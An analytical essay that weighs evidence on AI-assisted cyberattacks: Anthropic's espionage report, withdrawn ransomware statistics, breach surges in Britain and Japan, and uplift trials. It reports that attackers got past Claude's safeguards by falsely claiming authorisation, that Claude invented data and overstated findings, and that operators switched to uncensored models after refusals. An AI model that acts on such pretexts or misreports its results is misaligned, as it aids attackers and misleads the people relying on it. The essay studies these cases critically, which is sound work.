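Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as discoveries. The operators had to check what it told them, which slowed them down. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses that need accurate work, so its admission of these errors is more believable than the parts of the report that make Claude look good. The errors also mean that a log entry in which Claude reports a successful break-in does not prove that the break-in happened.

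### Where the 80–90% comes from

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of "all tactical work", and most news coverage led with that number. The company inferred this figure from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It did not publish a count or define a unit of work.

The report includes two timed examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is about 1% to 14%, mostly below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole operation. If the share were measured in requests sent, it would be close to zero. Anthropic's figure must therefore measure something else or include human work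 that the examples omit.

Accounts also differ on what the percentage measures. In the full report it is a share of tactical work, and in the shorter post it is a share of "the campaign". In December 2025 Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to two House subcommittees that it was 80 to 90% of the work that humans previously had to do, according to the transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations wrote of AI agents executing "up to 90% of the attack". These later versions are broader than the original because they aren't limited to tactical work. People did the non-tactical work of choosing the targets and building the program that ran Claude.

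Anthropic also had to correct the request rate in its shorter post, which at first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second, so the original rate had been hundreds of times too high.

### Why a share of the work is not uplift

Graham's own definition of uplift requires a counterfactual baseline, which the share of the work done by AI doesn't provide. Ordinary hacking software already does most of the work in many intrusions, if work is measured in requests sent or hours run. A network scanner can check thousands of addresses unattended, but doing 99% of the checking doesn't mean it has made its user a hundred times more dangerous.

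Suppose a group employs ten people, uses the usual scripts, and breaks into 4 of 30 targets. The next year it uses Claude and one person, and again breaks into 4 of 30. AI now does about 90% of the work, but there are no more victims than before. Saving nine salaries is still real uplift, and there will be more victims if those nine people attack someone else. A model that did only 2% of the work might also be responsible for every break-in, if it found the one flaw that the staff could not.

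Wasted effort also raises Claude's share of the work. If Claude does 80 tasks and people do 20, its share is 80%. If Claude then runs 100 pointless scans, its share becomes 90%, though the attack is no more effective. Some of Claude's work in this campaign was probably wasted, given how often it overstated what it had found.

Graham comes closer to measuring uplift in his written testimony, where he gives a preliminary estimate that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. That estimate is about labour saved, but he supports it with the same 80–90% share, and it matters a great deal which ten people he has in mind. A well-resourced spying group would have its own scripts, so ten people typing commands by hand are a weak baseline for it.

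The speed of the requests is better evidence, though for a narrower claim. No person types several requests a second for long, so the pace strongly suggests that software was operating Claude, as Anthropic argues. It doesn't show that the attack was faster than one run with conventional automated tools. But those tools usually can't interpret an unfamiliar network and decide what to try next, which a person normally does, so Claude probably saved the group a lot of skilled labour. We can't tell whether the group broke into more places than it otherwise would have, because nobody has published its success rate without Claude.

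### What the logs can settle

Anthropic could read directly from its records which accounts sent requests, when they sent them, what they asked for, which tools Claude used and what those tools returned. These records are much better evidence of AI's contribution than a former fighter's memory of a chatbot's advice, because when Claude itself tries a stolen password on a victim's server, the logged command is part of the attack.

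Other questions need evidence that the company doesn't have, or has only in part.

| Question | What the logs hold | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| What did the accounts ask for, and when? | The requests themselves | Nothing more is needed |
| Did a break-in work? | Replies from the tools, and Claude's summaries of them | The victim's own records |
| Who was the operator? | Connection addresses, language, working hours | Seized devices, intelligence, a confession |
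| What happened to the stolen data? | Very little once it left the session | Intelligence on the group, or the data turning up elsewhere |
| What could the group have done with ordinary tools? | Nothing | Its earlier campaigns, or a controlled trial |

Anthropic is careful about some of these limits, writing only that evidence "suggests" the group later passed its access to other teams. It is less careful when it says the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across other companies' leading models, right after admitting that it can see only how people use Claude. That claim was a guess in November 2025, though later evidence seems to support it.

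### From an account to a government

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but the November report did not give the reasons for this conclusion. Graham gave them a month later: technical evidence from the network the operators used to hide their connections, the match between the targets and known Chinese interests, and the operators' schedule, which followed Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays.

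The working hours are only decent evidence of location. Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, and a hacker who wanted to look Chinese could keep the same hours. The clue also gets weaker as AI does more of the work, because only the human approvals show when anyone was awake. The holiday clue is a little puzzling, because China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October that year. Graham said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, which puts the attack in September. The holiday clue presumably comes from the accounts' activity before or after the attack.

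Evidence that hackers work in China does not establish that they work for the Chinese state. Suppose the probability of keeping Chinese office hours is 0.8 for state hackers, 0.6 for Chinese freelancers and 0.1 for people elsewhere. The hours then favour state hackers over people elsewhere by 8 to 1, but over freelancers by only 1.3 to 1. Freelancers are a realistic alternative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators targeting about fifty organisations, including foreign governments. Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one was applying for a hacking job at a security company.

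The hidden network could be Graham's strongest reason if the same servers had appeared in earlier operations that other investigators traced to the state. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic did not publish the details. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, but he would have said so whether or not the state was behind the campaign.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, now has an entry for the campaign. The entry attributes the attack to a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. Almost every line in it cites one source, evidently Anthropic's own report, so it doesn't independently corroborate that report.

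The account used in an attack can also belong to someone innocent. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking political hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a company's models. The hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, so an investigator who relied only on the account name would have suspected a victim of the theft.

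### The critics

Security researchers criticised the report within days, mainly for what it left out. Threat reports normally include indicators of compromise, meaning network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none and did not name the open-source tools the attackers used. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a specialist known as djnn, who complained that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* cites another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, who criticised the lack of indicators.

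The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also concluded that a hacking group was using language models, but it inferred this from outside, based on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns. Volexity acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove AI use, and it published its indicators. Its evidence was weaker than Anthropic's, but other researchers could examine it.

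Some critics said Anthropic had published the report out of self-interest. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said Anthropic was scaring people "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". Meta also had a stake in the matter, because it had released many models that anyone could download. Such a motive is a reason to want more evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the attack did not happen.

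Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", as quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. His objection now looks weak, because researchers at Cisco have since found many attackers who got past safeguards on several companies' products simply by saying that they owned the system or had permission.

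Others objected that the campaign involved nothing new. Tim Mitchell of the security firm Sophos told TechRadar that the attackers seemed to have used existing tools, with an AI agent in place of the person who would normally operate them. Anthropic doesn't dispute this. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. But Mitchell, though sceptical, accepted that defenders would have much less time to notice such an attack, which is a claim of uplift in speed.

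Anthropic wrote that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is poor evidence for that, because by Anthropic's own account the attackers were well resourced and professionally coordinated.

### Why a company might withhold its logs

Anthropic had some good reasons for keeping the logs private. The logs would contain victims' passwords, maps of their internal networks and samples of the stolen data. Publishing the prompts would give other attackers a method that had worked, and publishing the detection rules would help this group avoid detection next time. A company that published conversations whenever it suspected a crime would also eventually expose an innocent customer, particularly when criminals use stolen keys.

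Companies would also have reason to share less if they lost their legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share data about threats. Shri Thanedar, a Democratic congressman, reminded the December hearing that the act was due to expire the following month.

Graham said that Anthropic had privately given technical indicators to partners, including other AI companies. This answers part of the criticism, since a warning can protect people without being public. But private sharing did not help organisations outside that group of partners, and it left the public unable to test the report.

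None of these reasons explains why Anthropic could not name a common scanning tool or print a few network addresses. Its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise and snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic could probably have published more in 2025.

An outside investigator could also read the logs in confidence and publish only a verdict, or a victim could confirm the break-in. One case in the 2026 report comes close to having this kind of outside confirmation. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage actor that hijacked hotel WiFi to infect guests' devices, and notes that Microsoft had published its own report on the method in July. Microsoft's report is good corroboration of the attack, but Anthropic's account of Claude's part in it still depends on Anthropic's logs.

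Anthropic had reasons both to play up the attack and to play it down. The November report advertised how capable Claude was and how well the company watched for abuse. Graham also used the case to argue for policies that Anthropic favours, including government testing of models and limits on selling advanced chips to China. But the report revealed that the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards with a simple lie, and Graham told Congress that they had up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed. He accordingly stressed that the problem affects every developer. Claims about Claude's autonomy help sell Claude, so they need more support than the admissions that most break-ins failed.

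Anthropic called the campaign "AI-orchestrated". The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release announcing the hearing, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". The committee's description fits the evidence better, since people approved each major step.

### 832 banned accounts

One dramatic case is weak evidence about ordinary misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. It chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample of banned accounts.

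Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network they had already entered. The summaries are useful evidence of what attackers ask for, but much weaker evidence of whether the malware worked or whether anyone used it.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, a user who built working malware but had no known victim still gets a substantial score. The authors say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The spying group from November 2025 got 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores.

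The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they allow that better detection may have contributed. Better detection alone could explain the whole rise. Suppose that in each half-year 1,000 people misuse Claude, 300 of them dangerous and 700 less so, and that Anthropic always catches 17% of the less dangerous group, or 119 people. If it catches 20% of the dangerous group in the first half-year (60 people), they make up 34% of those it bans. If its methods improve and it catches 50% in the second (150 people), they make up 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

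These numbers are invented, and the reported rise may well be partly genuine. But the techniques changed little, and the median account used 16 of them in both halves of the year. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, treats these shifts as evidence that attackers are using AI deeper inside networks. The shifts do point that way, but they are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in risky accounts.

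Guru and colleagues also report that lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. Those who used it averaged 56, compared with 47 for everyone. Their scoring weights that technique heavily, which may explain some of the link. None of these figures measures uplift, because there is no comparison group of attackers who worked without AI.

### Files on the attackers' machines

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's threat research group, published a study based on a different kind of log. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave files on the computers where they run, including the user's prompts and standing instructions. Talos collected such files from attackers who had failed to protect them, so it did not have to rely on an AI company's choice of cases. It could often see the attacker's other files too, and learn from them what happened next.

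That extra context can reduce AI's apparent role. One Turkish-speaking operator broke into poorly protected file-sharing programs and used the machines running them to mine cryptocurrency. Up to 582 machines were mining at once, and payment records showed that the scheme earned money. There were signs of AI use throughout the operator's servers, but the recovered conversations did not connect AI to building or running the mining software. Talos's evidence therefore shows that the operator used AI, but not that AI helped with the mining. Someone who knew only that a successful criminal used AI heavily might have assumed that AI was behind the crime.

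In another case, an operator used AI to build a system for sending bulk email and to draft a manipulative political campaign promoting a game. Talos could confirm that the AI wrote the messages but not that anyone sent them. The system had many faults, and the AI spent much of its time fixing problems its earlier changes had caused. A third operator, who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, had AI try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked, though a count of AI actions would make this look like a major attack.

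In a more serious case, a French-speaking operator used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for harvesting passwords and keys. The files contained data from what appeared to be 54 victims. Talos recovered the instructions written for the AI and the resulting programs and output, but no conversation in this case. Talos judged the operator to be intermediate at running intrusions but weaker as a programmer. The recovered material is good evidence that AI contributed, but it doesn't show how much the operator could have built alone.

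Talos is cautious about who these people were. It treats language as strong evidence that the cryptocurrency miner speaks Turkish, weaker evidence that he or she lives in Türkiye, and insufficient evidence of nationality. It is less cautious when it writes that attackers' use of AI "is exploding", because the study doesn't give the size of its collection or a count from an earlier year, so it can't show how fast that use is growing. Its sample also leans towards careless people, since a careful attacker would not have left the files exposed.

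Talos and Anthropic appear to disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. Talos found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices got crude tools that they could not repair, while experts built very effective ones. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between technical skill and the rest of their risk score. But that score measures how worrying an account's activity looks, whereas Talos judged the results of the activity. A novice and an expert who ask for the same dangerous program may get similar scores, even if only the expert can make it work. Talos's evidence is therefore more relevant to who actually does harm, though it comes from case studies rather than measurement.

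### Models that leave no company logs

All of Anthropic's evidence depends on attackers using Anthropic's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer then has no account to ban and no record of the prompts.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates AI companies' logs as the clearest and most detailed source on how attackers use AI, but expects the logs to become less useful. Attackers have reason to switch from commercial models to downloadable ones when the two are about equally cost-effective, when commercial safeguards get too strict, or when an attack doesn't need the best model. They can also split an attack across several companies, so that each company sees only part of it.

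This makes a fall in recorded misuse hard to interpret. If 100 attackers use a company's model one year and 60 the next, the company may credit its safeguards. But if the number running their own models rose from 10 to 90 in the same period, the total rose from 110 to 150. Tighter safeguards could cause both the fall in attackers using the company's model and the rise in attackers running their own.

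Investigators then have to rely on what attackers leave elsewhere. Gambit Security, for example, got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and project files for Claude Code. Similar files can survive on a computer where the attacker runs a model locally, as can chat transcripts, which police can recover if they seize it. Without such records, investigators can only infer AI use from behavior, as Volexity did from a group's odd decisions and pace, and attackers can learn to disguise both.

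One of Talos's cases shows how a company's own record could mislead. A Spanish-speaking operator wanted to find weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram, but the first model resisted. The operator switched to an uncensored model, which did the work and, in at least one attack, copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The log kept by the first model's company would have ended with a refusal and looked like a success for the safeguards.

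## Attack statistics: the ransomware figure and the surge of autumn 2026

Testimony and company logs describe particular attackers. To find out whether AI has made attacks more common, researchers need to count attacks and have a rule for deciding which ones to attribute to AI. The best-known count of this kind covers ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) said that groups using AI were behind 80.83% of ransomware attacks, or 2,272 out of 2,811. Two of its four authors were affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI tools for managing cyber risk. The paper came out in April 2025, and MIT's business school withdrew it that autumn.

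### How an attack got its label

Siegel and colleagues listed eight ransomware groups that they believed used AI, and counted every attack by those groups in 2024 as an AI attack. LockBit's 815 attacks, RansomHub's 548 and the totals for six smaller groups add up to exactly 2,272. Under this method, if one member of LockBit had asked a chatbot to tidy up an email, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would count as AI attacks.

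The figure of 2,811, which the authors call the total of recorded events, is exactly the 2024 total for the ten groups in their table of the top "AI-associated" groups, so it also leaves out other ransomware groups. Two of the ten, Play and Medusa, are missing from the list of eight, and their 539 attacks are the other 19%. The percentage is therefore the eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, all of which the authors associate with AI. Security firms that track the groups' websites generally counted more than 5,000 victims that year. The eight groups' 2,272 attacks would be 45% of 5,000.

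The evidence that the eight groups used AI is thin. The authors cite advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, for four of them, including LockBit and RansomHub. Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who also criticised Anthropic's spying report, objected that the advisories never mentioned AI. The authors' source for Akira is a web page whose title forecasts that the group is "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025. Only the source on FunkSec, from the security firm Check Point, has a title that describes AI use already under way. FunkSec carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

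The paper has other errors that a specialist would notice. It attributes 117 attacks in 2023 to RansomHub, a group that first appeared in February 2024. It also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that followed fixed instructions.

### The withdrawal, and a second 80%

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, joined Beaumont in mocking the paper, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Hutchins complained that the paper seemed to count any group that used AI for anything at all, and never explained how that use was established. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

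Beaumont also wrote, in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that the firms that respond to break-ins keep finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". The firms' findings are good evidence about how attackers get in, though they don't show who or what wrote the malware. But his statement about ransomware is now out of date. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security firm Sophos, describes an attacker the firm found in May 2026 running about a dozen AI agents to write and test malware that could slip past security products. The attacker then used the results to deploy ransomware.

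The figure had circulated for months in a stronger form by the time MIT withdrew the paper. In the body of the paper, Siegel and colleagues attribute the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the groups behind them. In their summary, they write that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. The MIT group, CAMS, announced in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". All of these claims rest on one list of eight groups, so together they are no better evidence than the list.

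According to a February 2026 headline collected by TT Malware Log (2026), the security company Acronis found that 80% of ransomware groups promote AI features. Many of these groups rent their software to other criminals and advertise for customers, so the finding is about marketing. Someone who half remembers MIT's 80% figure could easily mistake this one for confirmation of it.

### Official warnings in autumn 2026

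The evidence that AI is changing the volume of attacks became much stronger a year after the withdrawal. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security teams built these frameworks to test their own defences. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also describes attackers delegating work to machines.

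This is a claim of contribution based on incidents, and the agency can name the software, which Siegel and colleagues could not do for most of their groups. It is also a fairly precise claim of uplift. The NCSC says that AI made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale, but that attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no new capability from the tools. However, "a marked rise" doesn't specify how large the rise was, so outsiders can't compare it with anything.

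Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that NCSC officials pointed to a surge in the number of software flaws companies were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. This statement and the later one can both be right. If there were 100 attacks in August and 100 in November, and AI was used in 10 of the first and 40 of the second, AI-assisted attacks would have risen fourfold with no change in the total. The earlier statement may also have relied on older data.

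On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The timing matches the NCSC's, but the two agencies share intelligence, so their warnings are probably not fully independent. An attacker can also target a power company without breaking into its systems.

### Japan's 830 reports

Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) reports that the commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The commission's own table, in *Recent Trends in Personal Data Leaks through Unauthorised Access* (2026), allows a comparison by day.

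| Month (2026) | Reports | Reports per day | Breaches affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

From April to June, companies filed 514 reports, or 5.6 a day. The October rate of about 52 a day was roughly nine times that, and about five times September's rate.

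The last column is the most worrying, because large breaches rose from 7 in three months to 22 in 16 days. Large cases rose faster than small ones, which is the opposite of what would have happened if alarmed companies had merely started reporting trivial suspicions. There are still few large cases, and some may turn out to be smaller, because the figures are preliminary and a company's first report may give the largest number of people who could be affected.

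### What else could raise the count

The reporting deadline presumably applied in the spring too, so it can't explain the jump by itself. But because it runs from the day of discovery, anything that makes companies look for old break-ins leads to many reports within days. Companies in Japan had several such prompts midway through the period counted. The commission issued an alert to businesses on 7 October (INTERNET Watch, *Personal Information Protection Commission Alerts Businesses*, 2026). Two days later, the government's National Cybersecurity Office told companies to check their access logs and their contractors (Hayashi, *National Cybersecurity Office Issues Alert after Leaks*, 2026).

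A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that hackers break into 20 Japanese companies a day and that normally only 5 of the 20 notice. Over 30 days, 450 break-ins go unnoticed. Then all the companies check their logs, find those 450, and notice all 20 new break-ins a day for the next 16 days. They file 770 reports, though the rate of break-ins hasn't changed. This is an extreme case, since no search finds everything and the alerts came about a week into the count, but half the effect would still be large.

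Yoshikawa (2026), in *Why Is Unauthorised Access Surging?*, asked Hiroaki Kuramochi, chief technology officer of the security firm Lac, about the surge. Kuramochi thought that the wave of announcements at the end of September came largely from investigations finishing at the same time. But he spoke on 6 October, before the commission released its figures, and the steady rise from June to September suggests that something had been growing for months.

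One attack can also produce many reports. The commission notes that a contractor and its client may both report the same event. *An "Abnormal Situation"* (Inoue, 2026) reports that ransomware hit part of a Japanese cloud service, IDCF Cloud, on 7 October and affected about 500 organisations. If all 500 had filed reports, the other 330 reports would amount to about 21 a day, twice September's rate instead of five times. The attack must account for fewer than 500 of the reports in the table, because some of those organisations were local governments, which the table leaves out. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a November attack on another provider, Plaid, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. That attack alone could in principle produce more reports than were filed in all of early October.

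A single flaw in popular software can have the same effect. In its 2025 review, the NCSC linked 29 of the incidents it had handled to three flaws, according to CPO Magazine. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that serious incidents in Britain rose by 50% that year, which the agency blamed on growing dependence on digital systems and more ransomware. So causes other than AI can explain a sharp rise.

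Inoue summarises an analysis by three security specialists of 81 breaches in Japan since July. The specialists traced nine to known flaws in shared software, four to weak passwords or login systems, and three to faults specific to a single website. The other 65 victims had published too little for anyone to identify the cause. Some attacks came from the same internet addresses, so one group may have carried out several of them. Kuramochi had seen no public evidence of a single attacker, but outsiders could not rule one out because four fifths of the cases were unexplained.

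### The case for AI in Japan, and a better comparison

The number of reports is strong evidence that Japanese companies discovered many more breaches in October, and fairly good evidence that hackers committed more. It does not show who or what helped the hackers. The National Cybersecurity Office nevertheless judged it highly likely that attackers were using AI to examine targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *Similar Cyberattacks May Continue* (2026).

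The three specialists explain the reasoning behind that kind of judgement. They had found no log or trace that proved AI use, but the attackers were probing so many websites for so many kinds of fault that doing it by hand seemed unrealistic. The specialists concluded that AI use was harder to deny than to accept. Like the request rate in Anthropic's spying case, the scale of the probing rules out manual work but not conventional software. Their argument is stronger on faults peculiar to one site, which ordinary scanners handle badly and which used to need a patient human. They say that logs from actual incidents showed attackers looking for these faults. Together with the NCSC's reports from the same months, this makes it likely that AI contributed to the Japanese surge, though how much of the ninefold rise it accounts for is still unknown.

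A better count would use the date of each break-in instead of the date of the report, and would count an attack on a cloud provider once. It would also need a control, which could be reports of breaches that involve no hacker, such as emails sent to the wrong customers. If hacking reports rose ninefold while reports of misdirected emails rose threefold, greater willingness to report could account for a factor of three, leaving a factor of about three to explain.

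That control wouldn't correct for companies searching their logs, which turns up hackers but not misdirected emails. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting attacks on decoy servers, which they put online to attract attackers. These servers record every attempt, so the count doesn't depend on whether a company is paying attention. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers would also have to separate attacks run by AI agents from those run by older software. If attacks by AI agents rise while the others stay level, AI is probably adding attacks. If the others fall by as much as the AI attacks rise, attackers are changing tools.

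### The Binance theft

It is difficult to decide what share of an attack to attribute to AI, even in a single well-investigated case. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

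Sham recruitment is an old North Korean method and does not need AI. In 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, hackers used a fake job offer to get into the company behind the online game *Axie Infinity* and stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed North Korea for that theft too, which makes it a good baseline for the human part of the Binance operation. The hackers may have used AI to prepare the Binance interviews, and that could have saved them time, but the same country's hackers had already carried out a similar operation without chatbots.

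The AI tool belonged to Binance, the victim of the attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

Segal's distinction changes the baseline to what the same hackers would have done if Binance had never installed the tool. They might have failed, or taken over an employee's account instead. Keeping North Korea away from every commercial chatbot might not have prevented the theft, but limiting what Binance's tool could do might have. Binance's account of the hijacking is fairly believable because the company had nothing to gain from admitting that its own software had let the thieves in.

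The case could also distort any total of losses from "AI-enabled" crime. It would add $6.3 billion to a total that includes every theft involving AI, but might add nothing to one that includes only thefts in which criminals used AI for help.

### Signs of AI in the evidence

When investigators have no company logs, they look for traces such as the style of the code. In 2024 researchers at the security firm Proofpoint suspected that a chatbot had written a malicious script, because every part of it had a neat, grammatical comment explaining it, which criminals seldom write. Siegel and colleagues put the group that used the script on their list of AI-powered attackers. But the group could have copied the script from someone else or followed a tutorial. This sign is also becoming less reliable, because AI now writes a great deal of ordinary software, and attackers who borrow public code will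 often copy AI's style with it. Attackers who want to hide their use of AI can also delete the comments.

Speed is another sign. In an attack that the security firm Sysdig named JadePuffer, an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and continued the attack, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). A person could hardly work that fast. But a conventional program could switch between stored versions of its code even faster, so investigators need to check that the new code responds to the particular error that stopped the old one. Sophos had better evidence in its May case, because the attacker's agents saved each version of their work. Those versions show how about 80 modules developed, and Sophos estimates that the agents did in days what would have taken weeks by hand.

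Mistakes can be revealing too. JadePuffer's ransom demand included a bitcoin address that the AI may have made up, and the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that anyone could reverse. Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel called such details questionable. A careless human could also paste in a wrong address. If the AI did invent the address, it contributed to the attack but may have given the attacker negative uplift, because the attacker would not have received any ransom sent there. A Sysdig specialist told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation. That may be true of causing the damage, but not necessarily of collecting a ransom.

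Prompts recovered from a program are good evidence that it was meant to use a language model, but they don't show that anyone used the program against a victim. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which contained complete instructions for a model. Trend Micro's *What Is AI-Driven Malware?* (2025) explains that PromptLock turned out to be an experiment by academic researchers.

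Even a real attacker's prompts don't prove that the attack succeeded. The security firm Gambit reported that a hacker had used Claude, with help from ChatGPT, to break into Mexican government bodies and take records on about 195 million people. *The Impact of AI Misuse on Advanced Cyberattack Campaigns* (Sasaki, 2026) reports that two of the named victims, the national electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, denied being breached. Victims have an obvious reason to deny a breach, but an AI's report of success isn't proof either, since the AI in the spying case reported by Anthropic invented findings.

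### The interest of security vendors

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Safe Security is the clearest example. Siegel and colleagues advise readers to adopt AI-driven risk assessment and cite a post on Safe Security's blog as their source. Beaumont reported that Siegel and other MIT academics sat on the company's advisory board and that the paper did not disclose this.

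Some of what vendors publish is worth using, because they see inside thousands of victims' networks and hardly anyone else does. They also don't always gain from making AI look as dangerous as possible. Sophos, for example, stresses that attackers using AI still have to get in, move around and take data out by routes that defenders can observe. This is probably true, but Sophos sells monitoring and so has an interest in customers believing it.

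Kuramochi's comments deserve more weight for the same reason. Lac sells security services, and he was speaking when Japanese companies were frightened and ready to spend. Yet he told Yoshikawa that no public information showed that AI agents were used in any of the breaches, though he expected AI to reduce the time and expertise that attacks require.

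## Controlled trials: does AI help people hack or do dangerous biology?

Attack statistics can't show what the same attackers would have done without AI. An uplift trial comes closer by giving everyone the same task but only some people an AI model. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so any difference in skill or determination between the groups is due to chance. The control group gets ordinary internet access, and its results are used to estimate how the other group would have done without the model. Judges score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' results is the estimated uplift.

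Chance can still put more of the skilled people in one group, so the estimate needs a margin of error. If 10 of 50 people succeed without AI and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points. (If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true uplift.) The result is consistent with a large gain, but also with no gain or a small loss.

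NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, shows why random assignment matters. About 73% of the teams that used AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But the teams chose whether to use AI agents, so selection bias could explain some of the gap, because people who can set up AI agents are probably better with computers than the average entrant.

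Trials also record people who follow bad advice and give up, and who rarely appear in police files or news stories. Researchers can therefore find that a model made no difference or even hindered the people using it.

### RAND's hacking trial

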